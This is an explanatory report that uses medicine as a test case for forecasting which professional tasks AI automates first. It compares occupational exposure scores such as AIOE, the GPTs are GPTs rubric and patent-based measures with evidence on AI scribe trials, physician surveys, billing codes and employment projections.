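# Forecasting which professional tasks AI automates first: medicine as a test case

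## Why use medicine to test forecasts of automation?

Economists have long tried to forecast which work machines will take over and when. For artificial intelligence (AI), researchers now often split a job into its tasks, estimate how far AI could do each one, and add up the estimates. The forecaster then has to predict which of those tasks AI will take over first.

It is hard to predict the order in which AI will automate a family doctor's tasks. The US government's occupational database lists 13 tasks for *Family Medicine Physicians*, including interpreting tests to diagnose a patient, prescribing treatment, keeping records, explaining results, training residents and, as a supplementary task, operating. Most forecasters would expect record-keeping to be automated early, since software that writes text is now cheap. Diagnosis is harder to place. Doctors need seven years or more of training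 after college to learn it, which suggests that it will be automated late, but it consists of drawing a conclusion from information, which suggests that it will be automated well before injections or surgery. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, compares the abilities of current AI with the requirements of occupations. It finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing, and furthest from meeting those of work that calls for judgement in context, interpersonal understanding and responsibility. Diagnosis involves both kinds of work. Confident guesses about the order have been wrong before, as with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, and medicine is one of the few fields with enough evidence to check them.

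### Tasks, exposure and adoption

A task is one piece of work within a job, such as reading a scan or writing a visit note. An occupation is a group of jobs with largely the same tasks. The standard US list of both is O*NET, a free database sponsored by the Department of Labor and updated quarterly. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) analysed version 30.2, which covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs.

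An exposure score estimates how much of a task or occupation AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. The most common test is whether access to an AI system would let a worker finish the task in half the time at the same quality. A person may still do a task that passes this test, only faster. Mouchel and colleagues therefore distinguish exposure from displacement, actual use and wage forecasts. Similarly, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call the most widely cited scores, which date from 2023, "signals, not forecasts" because each score measures what one model could do at one moment.

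Adoption is the use of AI for a task in ordinary practice. It can be much lower than exposure, for instance when a clinic's software does not connect to its patient records.

The tools clinicians have adopted differ in how much of the task they do. Assistive AI produces something that a clinician reviews before it affects a patient. Autonomous AI decides a patient's case without a clinician approving that case, and only this kind replaces a person on the task. The difference is sign-off, in which a licensed clinician approves a report, note or prescription and becomes answerable for it.

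The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the billing codes US doctors use, separates assistive from autonomous software differently. Its *CPT Appendix S* sorts medical software by what it produces. Assistive software highlights relevant data, augmentative software computes a score or index, and autonomous software interprets the data itself. Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject each recommendation, so a product can be autonomous for billing and assistive in the sense used above. At Level II, the software goes ahead with an action unless someone cancels it in time. At Level III, it starts the action itself, and a physician oversees its performance and can step in.

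### Four outcomes, and one visit note

A forecast that AI "will take over" a task may be about any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Question | Main evidence in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can AI do the task well enough? | Accuracy studies, simulations, randomised trials |
| Adoption | Do clinicians use it in ordinary practice? | Surveys, billing claims, usage logs |
| Autonomy | Does it act without sign-off? | Device authorisations, state rules, billing categories |
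| Employment | Do the number of jobs and the pay change? | Government employment statistics |

The answer for the visit note, a doctor's record of a consultation, differs in each row. For capability, it is largely yes. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* tested ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, in simulated primary-care visits. Documentation took 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a fall of 69%. That easily passes the halving test on time alone, though clinicians still had to review and edit the draft.

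In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28% of physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Clinicians who have the software also don't always use it. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems. Of the 1,809 who received access to an AI scribe, 577 used it for at least half of their notes and 780 for fewer, while usage data were missing for the other 452. Access was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a cut of about a tenth. The 69% cut in the simulation is much larger, but the simulation timed only visits in which the clinician used the tool, while the clinic study averaged over many people who often did not.

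In normal use, an ambient scribe does not act autonomously, since it writes a draft that a clinician approves. In US hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate the entry in the medical record. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* gives a further, practical reason for approval. Dictation software only turns speech into text, but an ambient scribe also interprets the conversation, so it can leave out a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up.

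Employment projections differ among medical occupations. Medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recorded speech into written reports, held about 42,000 US jobs in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* projects a 4% decline by 2035, because speech and language software lets physicians document visits as they happen. The bureau's *Physicians and Surgeons* projects that doctors' employment will rise by 4% over the same decade, from 862,800 to 894,100, as the population ages and chronic illness spreads. The projected decline for transcriptionists is small given that software can now do their central task, perhaps partly because the job has already changed. Transcriptionists now commonly listen to a recording and correct the draft that speech recognition produced.

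### What happens to a job when it loses a task

Economists explain such differences with a task-based view of work. *A task-based approach to inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) describes production as a set of tasks divided among machines, skilled workers and unskilled workers. In this account, automation increases the number of tasks that machines can do, which always reduces the share of income that goes to labour. It may also reduce wages and employment, but it makes production cheaper, which can raise demand for the work that people still do.

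A job can be seen as a bundle of tasks. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults with patients, coordinates with other physicians, manages staff and documents findings. When software takes over one of these tasks, the effect on the radiologist depends on which tasks remain.

Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that computers affected in similar ways over about four decades. Accounting clerks lost the filing and basic arithmetic and kept the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people qualified for the job that remained, so wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations, which had been the skilled part, and kept the counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so employment grew by 175% and wages fell by 13%. Counting the automated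 tasks would not have revealed this difference. Across 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018, Autor and Thompson also found that wages tended to rise and employment to fall when an occupation came to require more expertise, and that the reverse happened when it came to require less.

The order of automation matters in medicine for the same reason. If AI takes over doctors' paperwork first, the remaining work requires more expertise than before. If it takes over diagnosis first, nurses or physician assistants might be able to do some of the remaining work, where the law allows it.

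The other part of the calculation is demand. Suppose a doctor spends a quarter of her hours on notes and AI halves that time. The same number of patients would then need 12.5% fewer doctor-hours. But if shorter waits bring in about 14% more visits (1 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 1.14), the need for doctors stays the same, and if they bring in more than that, it rises. Demand elasticity is how strongly the quantity of a service people want responds to its price or waiting time. Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians with scribes delivered 0.49 more visits a week, an increase of 1.7%, so some of the saved time probably went into seeing more patients.

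Demand can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2023 scores put general pediatricians at 48% exposure, which Mouchel and colleagues suspect is too high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slow growth for pediatricians, 1% by 2035, but attributes it to a shrinking number of children, so it would be a mistake to treat the slow growth as an effect of AI exposure.

*GPTs are GPTs*, the 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues behind those scores, concedes that its task-based analysis would largely fail if lists of tasks do not describe how people do most of their work. Lund and colleagues argue that such lists leave out tacit knowledge, relationships and the workflow that joins one task to the next. They also cite a replication in which three newer AI models scored the same work. The scores differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental with physical tasks. Much clinical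 work is of that kind, so medicine tests the method where its scores are least consistent. The lists also go out of date. The 13 tasks listed for family doctors do not include checking notes written by software, which some doctors now do every day.

### What medicine records about its use of AI

AI use is better documented in medicine than in most fields. Makers of software that diagnoses disease generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator, before they can sell it, so there is a public record of what the regulator has accepted and for what purpose. Researchers can also count how often clinics charge for a service under its CPT code, the US billing code for medical services. According to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one code classified as AI in 2021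 and has since gained 43, in fields such as cardiology, ophthalmology and insulin dosing. Most new AI services start with a temporary code, partly to collect data on use and outcomes.

Clinicians keep patients' records and do most of their paperwork in electronic health record software, which logs the minutes they spend on it. Rotenstein and colleagues measured time savings from these logs rather than from doctors' estimates. Some health systems also run randomised trials. One trial compared two brands of scribe with ordinary practice. One brand cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other made no measurable difference, though both would get the same exposure score for "writing notes".

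All of these records have gaps that can mislead. Billing codes cover AI whose output helps to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Software that drafts notes does not obviously qualify, so billing claims would miss one of the most common uses of AI in clinics. Surveys capture that use, but their results depend on how researchers word and count the answers. The AMA reports that 81% of physicians use or are aware of AI in their practice, but 72% use it for at least one purpose, and the other 9% are unsure which uses their practice offers. Rotenstein and colleagues counted clinicians as adopters from the day they got access, even if they never opened the software. Claims about adoption are more reliable when two of these sources agree.

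### Where medicine is unlike other work

Some features of medicine make it a poor guide to other occupations. Every US state requires physicians to hold a licence, so a clinic cannot hand a licensed decision to software as freely as a warehouse company can hand over its inventory calculations. Malpractice law also slows automation. Patients can sue the clinician, who therefore has a reason to check an AI's output even when it is nearly always right. When the AMA asked physicians which regulatory actions would make them more likely to adopt AI, the top answer was clear liability frameworks.

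In medicine, an insurer or a government programme also pays most of the bill, so the patient who would gain from a faster service often does not decide whether the clinic buys it. Prices affect demand less than in an ordinary market, which makes waiting time matter more.

Licensing, malpractice law and third-party payment affect whether clinics use AI, whether it acts alone and what happens to jobs much more than they affect what AI can do. Medicine is therefore a reasonable place to check whether exposure scores identify the tasks that AI can do, but it probably understates how soon capable systems will work unsupervised in less regulated professions. Translators and advertising copywriters need no licence, and no federal rule requires a signature on their work, so they could be replaced much sooner than clinicians with the same exposure score. Most of the evidence above is American, and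 results may differ in countries with other payment systems.

High pay partly offsets medicine's bias towards delayed automation. The median US physician earned $275,930 in May 2025, against $50,980 for all workers, so hospitals have a stronger reason than most employers to pay for software that saves an hour of work.

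## How do exposure methods score the tasks in a medical job?

Researchers score exposure in four main ways. They compare the wording of patents with that of tasks, link AI applications to the abilities a job requires, ask raters whether AI would save time on each task, or compare current AI's capabilities with a job's requirements. For doctors, the results depend heavily on the method. Under one common score, about 90% of a family doctor's tasks are exposed, while in another index the typical task of a general practitioner falls in the "not exposed" band.

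### Patents, abilities and capabilities

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2020) treats patents as a record of what inventors want machines to do. Webb took verb-noun pairs from the titles of AI patents, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores high if its pairs are common in AI patents, so a doctor's diagnostic work would score high if inventors had filed many patents on diagnosing disease. An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. Webb calculated separate scores for AI, other software and robots. The method does not depend on anyone's opinion of what AI can do, but a patented invention may never have worked in a clinic. Webb's patents also predate the current large language models (LLMs), the text-trained models behind chatbots.

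Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) started from abilities instead of tasks when they built the AI Occupational Exposure index, or AIOE. They took ten applications of AI, including image recognition, speech recognition, translation and reading comprehension, and the 52 human abilities that O*NET lists, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. Crowd workers rated how closely each application related to each ability. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure, A. O*NET supplies two more numbers for each ability in each occupation, its importance (I) and the level the work requires (L). The index averages the exposure of all the abilities, giving more weight to those the occupation relies on:

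AIOE = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

Both sums run over the 52 abilities. Suppose there were only two, oral comprehension with an exposure of 6 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 2. A doctor for whom L × I is 20 for comprehension and 5 for dexterity would score (6 × 20 + 2 × 5) ÷ 25 = 5.2. A nursing aide with 8 for comprehension and 12 for dexterity would score (6 × 8 + 2 × 12) ÷ 20 = 3.6. These numbers are invented, but oral comprehension is also important for real doctors. *Family Medicine Physicians*, a page on the website Singulariki, which republishes O*NET and exposure data, gives the highest importance to problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong), oral comprehension and oral expression. AIOE gives one number for the whole occupation, so it can't help predict whether AI will take over diagnosis before visit notes.

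*The OECD AI exposure measure*, from 2026, rates AI in nine cognitive, social and physical domains. An occupation's AI Capability Gap index is the gap between those ratings and the occupation's requirements, so a low number means high potential exposure. The measure is intended to cover the next five to ten years. It also distinguishes occupations most exposed to language and reasoning systems from those most exposed to robotics, machine vision and AI that acts through a physical body. This distinction is useful in medicine, where a radiologist's exposure should depend heavily on machine vision and a nursing aide's on robots that can lift a patient. A forecaster could learn little about either from progress in chatbots.

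### The time-saving rubric

The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Its raters applied the halving test to O*NET's tasks and sorted them into four categories. The medical examples for E0 and E2 below come from the study's published ratings, while those for E1 and E3 were classified by applying its wording.

| Category | When a task belongs in it | Medical example |
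|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time at equal quality, or the task needs a lot of human interaction | Coordinating work with nurses and therapists |
| E1 | An LLM in a chat window can halve the time | Translating a patient leaflet |
| E2 | The LLM alone cannot, but software built on it could | Prescribing allergy medication |
| E3 | An LLM together with a system that reads and creates images could | Reading a scanned referral letter |

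Under the rubric, the rater assumes a worker with average expertise, a laptop and no other physical tools, and an LLM that can take in 2,000 words at a time and lacks facts from the past year. Both LLM limits are out of date, so some tasks that belonged in E2 in 2023 would belong in E1 now. The rater also assumes that the image system cannot take accurate measurements from a picture, which matters for radiologists because they routinely measure tumours.

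Eloundou and colleagues rated prescribing E2, explaining that the LLM can suggest diagnoses and write the prescription and case notes but a human still has to make the final decision. A task can therefore score high on exposure even if a doctor has to approve every case.

Eloundou and colleagues combine an occupation's task ratings into three scores. They count E3 ratings as E2 and give tasks listed as core in O*NET twice the weight of supplementary ones.

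- α (alpha) is the share of tasks in E1.
- β (beta) is the share in E1 plus half the share in E2.
- γ (gamma, which the 2023 paper writes as ζ) is the share in E1 plus the whole share in E2.

The half weight in β reflects the extra investment needed to build and install the software. The estimated share of jobs affected depends heavily on the score used. A later version of *GPTs are GPTs* reports in its abstract that about 1.8% of jobs have more than half of their tasks affected by LLMs with simple interfaces, and that this rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included.

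### A family doctor's score

Singulariki has published ratings for several of the family doctor's 13 tasks. Three are rated E2: diagnosis (under *Order medical diagnostic or clinical tests*), prescribing (under *Prescribe treatments or therapies*), and talking patients through their results (under *Explain procedures and discuss test results or prescribed treatments with patients*). Working with other health professionals is rated E0 (under *Coordinate work with nurses, social workers, rehabilitation therapists, pharmacists, psychologists*).

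The other nine ratings follow from the occupation's published totals, which are 0.0 for α, 0.4 for β and 0.9 for γ. The occupation has 11 core tasks with a weight of 2 and two supplementary tasks with a weight of 1, which makes 24 units. If each task has a single rating, β and γ round to their published values only if exactly three units are E0 and none are E1. Coordination accounts for two of the E0 units. The third must be a supplementary task, probably surgery, because an LLM can't physically operate on a patient.

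| Task | Weight | Rating | Assumed share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe or administer treatment | 2 | E2 | 15% |
| Order, perform and interpret tests to diagnose | 2 | E2 | 20% |
| Collect, record and maintain patient information | 2 | E2 | 30% |
| Monitor patients and re-evaluate treatment | 2 | E2 | 8% |
| Explain procedures, results and treatments | 2 | E2 | 10% |
| Advise on diet, hygiene and prevention | 2 | E2 | 4% |
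| Direct nurses, students and other staff | 2 | E2 | 3% |
| Refer patients to specialists | 2 | E2 | 2% |
| Coordinate work with other health professionals | 2 | E0 | 4% |
| Plan or run health programmes | 2 | E2 | 1% |
| Train residents and students | 2 | E2 | 2% |
| Prepare statistical and other reports | 1 | E2 | 1% |
| Operate on patients | 1 | E0 | 0% |

With O*NET's weights, α is 0, β is 0.5 × 21 ÷ 24 = 0.44, and γ is 21 ÷ 24 = 0.88. Human raters gave the average occupation 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46. A family doctor is less exposed than average to a plain chatbot but nearly twice as exposed as average to software built on one, probably because almost everything a doctor does depends on the patient's records, which a chatbot can't access on its own.

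These ratings don't help predict the order of automation, because writing the record, reaching the diagnosis and prescribing the treatment all have the same rating. Some individual ratings also look arbitrary. Directing and coordinating nurses is E2, while coordinating work with nurses is E0, though a doctor might struggle to tell the two apart. Other tasks combine work that AI can do with work that it can't. "Prescribe or administer treatment" includes both choosing a vaccine, which software could help with, and injecting it.

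O*NET's weights reflect relevance and importance, not time. The O*NET page *Family Medicine Physicians* gives prescribing, diagnosing and record-keeping the same maximum importance of 100. The last column of the table therefore assumes a plausible division of a family doctor's week. It allots 30% to record-keeping, a little below the 36.3% of the visit that documentation took without a scribe in the simulated consultations. With these shares, γ rises to 0.96 and β to 0.48. The change is small because nearly all the tasks have the same rating.

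Weighting tasks by time matters much more when their ratings differ. E2 tasks get half weight because someone still has to build and install the software, but companies already sell ambient scribes. If record-keeping counted in full, β would rise from 0.44 to 0.48 with O*NET's weights, and from 0.48 to 0.63 with the time weights. Separating out the hands-on parts of tasks lowers the scores. If 10 of the 35 percentage points of time for prescribing and diagnosing went to work such as physical examinations and injections, and a rater put that work in E0, the time-weighted γ would fall from 0.96 to 0.86 and β from 0.63 to 0.58. Each of these choices is defensible, and depending on which are made, β ranges from 0.44 to 0.63 for the same doctor and nearly the same ratings.

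The public sees exposure scores without seeing the choices that produced them. NY AI Career Navigator, a career site for New York State, gives two figures for family doctors. One is that AI could help with about a third of their tasks, and the other is that it can help with or automate about 92%.

### Radiologists, nurses, aides and records staff

Radiologists score even higher on the rubric. Singulariki's *Radiologists* gives them rounded scores of 0.0 for α, 0.5 for β and 1.0 for γ. Their γ is higher than that of 90% of occupations, while family doctors' γ is higher than that of 75%. The rounded γ hides at least one exception, since NY AI Career Navigator lists giving patients radioactive substances as a task that AI is unlikely to speed up. Much of a radiologist's high score probably comes from text, such as patient histories and reports, because the rubric assumes an image system with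 very limited abilities.

Singulariki's *AI exposure across work* combines the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* with AIOE and ranks 950 occupations on the result.

| Occupation | Percentile on the combined index |
|---|---|
| Clinical data managers | 99th |
| General office clerks | 73rd |
| Radiologists | 68th |
| Family medicine physicians | 66th |
| Registered nurses | 47th |
| Medical assistants | 37th |
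| Licensed practical nurses | 25th |
| Orderlies | 0th |

In the 2023 study, GPT-4, one of OpenAI's LLMs, rated all the tasks of clinical data managers as exposed. These managers look after the databases of medical studies and are the nearest match in the table to medical records staff. The nearest match to nursing aides is orderlies, who move and lift patients and rank alongside roofers' helpers.

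The methods agree reasonably well about the two ends of this table, scoring work with records high and work with patients' bodies low. Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations at the top of Webb's robot ranking scored about 0.37 lower on β than those at the bottom, with other measures and pay held constant. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates of computerisation, made before LLMs, put medical assistants and practical nurses at nearly the same ranks as the table does.

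Exposure indexes disagree much more about doctors. Adding AIOE to the task ratings moves radiologists from the 90th percentile to the 68th, which suggests that AIOE ranks them well below where the rubric does. An index based on ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations, differs even more from the rubric. Singulariki's *Generalist Medical Practitioners* gives general practitioners an average of 0.29 on the index's scale from 0 to 1. That is higher than about 54% of occupations, but few if any of their 11 scored tasks reach the exposed part of the scale. Singulariki's *Specialist Medical Practitioners* gives specialists 0.27. Depending on which published index they cite, forecasters could claim that AI can speed up nine-tenths of a general practitioner's tasks or hardly any.

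### How much depends on the rater?

The rubric leaves a lot to the judgment of the person or model applying it. In the 2023 study, the human raters were the authors and contractors who had reviewed outputs for OpenAI. They knew LLMs well, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the raters did not come from a diverse range of occupations. GPT-4 rated the same tasks using nearly the same rubric.

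Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 82.1% of tasks for γ and 80.8% for α. For α, two raters choosing at random would have agreed about 75% of the time, because both the people and GPT-4 put only about 15% of tasks in E1. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was 0.65 for γ but only 0.22 for α. The α ratings identified a similar number of tasks that a chatbot can speed up, but often not the same tasks.

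The scores also depend on the rubric's wording. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a slightly reworded rubric, its average β across 750 occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26. The γ ratings from the two versions matched for 82.4% of tasks, so rewording the rubric changed about as many ratings as replacing human raters with GPT-4.

Eloundou and colleagues also noted that people and the model had trouble scoring some kinds of task, including those where a rule or norm calls for human oversight, judgement or empathy, such as making decisions or counselling. Much of medicine fits that description. These tasks may be hard to score because the halving test does not specify whether a doctor's checking time counts. If an AI drafts a diagnosis in seconds and the doctor still spends ten minutes confirming it, one rater may count the whole task as faster and another may see no saving.

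Newer models disagree with each other more than GPT-4 disagreed with the human raters. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models apply the rubric to the same tasks. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57%.

Yin and colleagues then tested whether this affects conclusions about jobs, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model rated the tasks. For counties, the estimate went from a statistically significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one. The conclusion of a study of AI and nurses' employment could therefore depend on which model did the rating.

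Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, trace the problem to zero-shot prompting, in which a researcher gives a model the task and the rubric but no evidence about how AI performs. They argue that exposure measures should rest on such evidence. Medicine has a good deal of it. A model rating the task of writing visit notes could use trials of AI scribes instead of general impressions, and anyone who read the trials differently could then challenge the rating.

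### Do the scores measure AI or thinking?

Even if all raters agreed, their scores might measure something other than AI. In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) compared AIOE, the GPT-4 ratings and Webb's patent scores across 773 occupations, and built simple indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each occupation requires.

| Score | Correlation with cognitive ability | Correlation with AIOE |
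|---|---|---|
| AIOE | 0.85 | 1 |
| GPT-4 ratings | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Webb's patent score | 0.13 | 0.03 |

AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings also correlated negatively with manual ability, at −0.91 and −0.83. Rai concludes that both scores are mostly new labels for cognitive work. In AIOE, the differences between AI applications barely matter, because a single common factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among them. Image recognition and translation should affect a radiologist and a medical interpreter differently, but the index can reflect little of that difference.

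Agreement between scores is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed exposure measures from several studies and found that they converge on high-wage jobs. In Rai's data, AIOE and the GPT-4 ratings rise with wages, but the relationship reverses after controlling for cognitive content. Eloundou and colleagues found that an earlier version of the Felten index was mostly unrelated to their scores after they controlled for other measures. Both results make sense if the two scores share their cognitive content and little else.

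This criticism does not apply to Webb's score, though Rai did not test whether that score measures exposure correctly. Its near-zero correlation with the other two could mean that it captures something about AI that they miss, or that patent titles are a poor guide to what AI can do.

In medicine, the scores therefore separate doctors from orderlies better than they separate one kind of cognitive work from another. Diagnosis and documentation are both cognitive tasks, and a forecaster can't use AIOE or the rubric to tell which will be automated first, because AIOE has no task scores and the rubric rates both tasks E2.

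### The case for using the scores anyway

The simplest reply from people who work with these scores is that a measure of exposure to AI should correlate with cognitive work, because AI mostly does cognitive work. In the presentation *Occupational Exposure to AI*, Seamans (2024), one of AIOE's creators, expects AI to affect mainly white-collar occupations, with a lot of variation within each. On this view, Rai's finding shows that the index works. I think this is half right. The correlation isn't a defect in itself, but if a score adds nothing to a plain measure of cognitive ability, researchers can't use it to separate the effect of AI from other things that affect office workers and doctors.

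*GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) compared GPT's ratings with human ones on more than 1,000 annotated tasks and found them generally indistinguishable. The results did not depend on the exact prompting strategy. But these tasks involved judging qualities of a text, such as how strongly a speech favours innovation, where the evidence is in the text itself. O*NET's one-line task descriptions don't include evidence about whether software can halve the time a doctor spends on a diagnosis, so the rater has to supply it from memory. That may be why exposure ratings are so much less stable.

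Defenders of exposure scores can also cite data on how people use AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* reports that 97% of the tasks observed in its data on Claude, the company's AI model, fall into categories that the 2023 study rated as feasible. There may also be no better measure available. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* argues that the estimates are valuable where reliable public data don't exist, but warns that most studies linking them to employment cannot isolate AI from other influences on the economy.

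A more constructive response to disagreement among exposure scores is to incorporate it into the score. A survey of newer methods by the AI company Cohere (2026) includes ensembles, which combine several exposure scores and give more weight to the most informative parts of each. Cohere notes that individual scores correlate weakly or even negatively with one another, and takes this as a sign that they measure different dimensions of exposure. Yin, in *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, wants public institutions to state the uncertainty openly.

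Three raters might score the family doctor's job differently. One accepts all the ratings in the table and gets a β of 0.44. A stricter rater decides that diagnosing, prescribing and monitoring depend too much on examining the patient and moves them to E0, which lowers β to 0.31. A more generous rater thinks current chatbots can halve the time for record-keeping, explaining and advising without extra software and moves them to E1, which raises β to 0.56. An index that reflected this disagreement would report 0.44 with a range from 0.31 to 0.56. A study of employment would use the whole range, which would make its estimates less certain. A forecaster could also look first for clinical evidence on the tasks the raters disagreed about.

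Combining raters does not remove an error that they all share, such as one caused by a task missing from O*NET's list.

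## Do exposure scores predict which occupations use AI?

Researchers can test exposure scores by comparing them with the AI use that workers report. In recent US data, the best scores explain about half of the differences in AI use between occupations, but in a German survey, exposure explains about a seventh. Medical tasks are among those for which the scores overestimate AI use the most.

To measure how much of the variation in adoption an exposure score explains, researchers draw the straight line that best predicts each occupation's adoption rate from its score. The score explains 100% of the variation if every occupation lies on the line, and none if the line does no better than guessing the average rate for every occupation.

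### What American workers report

The most detailed data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) pooled four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, with 13,920 employed respondents. Respondents saw the ten most important activities that O*NET lists for their occupation, and reported which ones they do and which ones they regularly use generative AI for (AI that creates text, images, audio or video). By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

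| Exposure score | Variation explained between occupations | Variation explained between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AIOE (2021) | 53% | no task scores |
| γ, chatbot plus all added software | 50% | 44% |
| β, added software at half weight | 40% | 34% |
| Webb's patent score | 23% | not compared |
| α, chatbot alone | 5% | 7% |

AIOE predates ChatGPT, so its 53% reflects a successful forecast, made when hardly anyone used the technology. The family doctor's job scores 0 on α and 0.9 on γ, so a forecaster who relied on α would have expected family doctors to use almost no AI. But α is a poor predictor of AI use in most occupations.

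The scores are much worse at predicting whether an individual worker uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation in whether that worker uses AI, and γ explains about 8%. Bick and colleagues also found that the task alone explained 11% of the variation in who used AI for it, while the task and the worker's identity together explained 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work while colleagues with the same duties use it for none, and use of AI scribes at the five US health systems was similarly uneven.

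AI use in clinical work is well below what exposure scores predict. Bick and colleagues used γ to predict a rate of use for every occupation and task, then listed the largest errors. Four of the ten tasks where predicted use most exceeded actual use are medical, and medical secretaries have the second-largest shortfall of any occupation.

| Occupation or task | Share who report using AI | Share predicted from γ |
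|---|---|---|
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 4.9% | 25.5% |
| Evaluating patients' conditions or treatments | 4.2% | 17.9% |
| Ordering medical tests or procedures | 14.3% | 27.8% |
| Preparing health or medical documents | 14.6% | 27.8% |

Exposure scores predict the same rate of AI use, 27.8%, for developing business or marketing plans and for ordering medical tests. But 52.1% of the people who develop such plans use AI, nearly four times the rate among people who order medical tests.

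Bick and colleagues suggest that regulation, privacy and liability limit AI use in the medical tasks, though their survey did not test this. Licensing can't be the whole explanation, because bank tellers and data entry keyers also use AI far less than predicted. For clerical workers, Bick and colleagues point to modest technology skills, weak incentives and rules about confidential data, all of which could also affect medical secretaries.

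The scores predict use better at the low end of the range. No respondent reported using generative AI to measure patients, collect specimens from them or prepare treatment areas, and only 10.4% of licensed practical nurses used it for any part of their work.

The survey probably understates AI use in clinics. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software. A doctor whose record system drafts notes, for example, may not think of that as generative AI. The survey's definition of generative AI also excludes software that flags a suspicious area on a scan. The task figures pool everyone who does the task, so "preparing medical documents" covers many people besides doctors. The AMA's figure for documentation among physicians was 28%, about twice the pooled figure and almost exactly what γ predicted.

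### Do newer scores predict better?

The scores in the table are based on old technology, so a newer score might do better. Dominski, Boes and Lee built one in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2026). They split O*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models rate each subtask at four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. The models rated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the subtask without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. The score is the average of these three ratings, with the human advantage rating reversed.

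Dominski and colleagues compared the result with the same US survey, using the 141 occupations that had a score and at least 20 respondents. Adoption averaged 45% and ranged from 5% to 87%. An occupation's exposure to the latest stage, agents, explained 32% of the variation in adoption, compared with 54% for γ in this sample. The rise in exposure from the first stage to the last explained 51%, and the rise from chatbots to reasoning models explained 60%.

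Changes in scores may predict reported use better than levels do because the survey covers only generative AI. Suppose one occupation's score rose from 20 to 50 and another's from 5 to 50. Their levels are now equal, but older machine learning could already do more of the first occupation's work. The first-stage scores had no relation to reported use, so subtracting them removes noise.

The improvement over γ is small for 141 occupations, and the new score had an advantage because its raters were recent models, which may have learned from their training data which occupations had taken up AI. The GPT-4 ratings behind γ date from 2023, before most of this use existed. Splitting the tasks made the scores track adoption only slightly better, although it should help with mixed entries such as "prescribe or administer treatment".

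Such scores can cover occupations too small for the survey to report on, but they don't measure AI use. For example, medical transcriptionists' exposure rose by 57.9 points on the 100-point scale, one of the ten largest rises of any occupation, but the survey had too few respondents from this small occupation to report how many use AI.

Which score predicts best also depends on which kind of AI researchers count. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) surveyed private Danish firms with at least five employees (2,326 responses in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024) and linked the responses to government records of each firm's workforce. They checked whether firms that employ people in exposed occupations were more likely to use AI. Scores built from expert assessments of AI's capabilities, including AIOE, predicted adoption better than Webb's patent score or the LLM scores of Eloundou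 and colleagues.

The LLM scores may have done worse in the Danish survey because it also covered machine learning, machine vision and voice recognition, which an LLM rubric does not cover. Medicine uses all of these. The sample leaves out public employers, which run most Danish hospitals, and only about a fifth of the firms approached replied.

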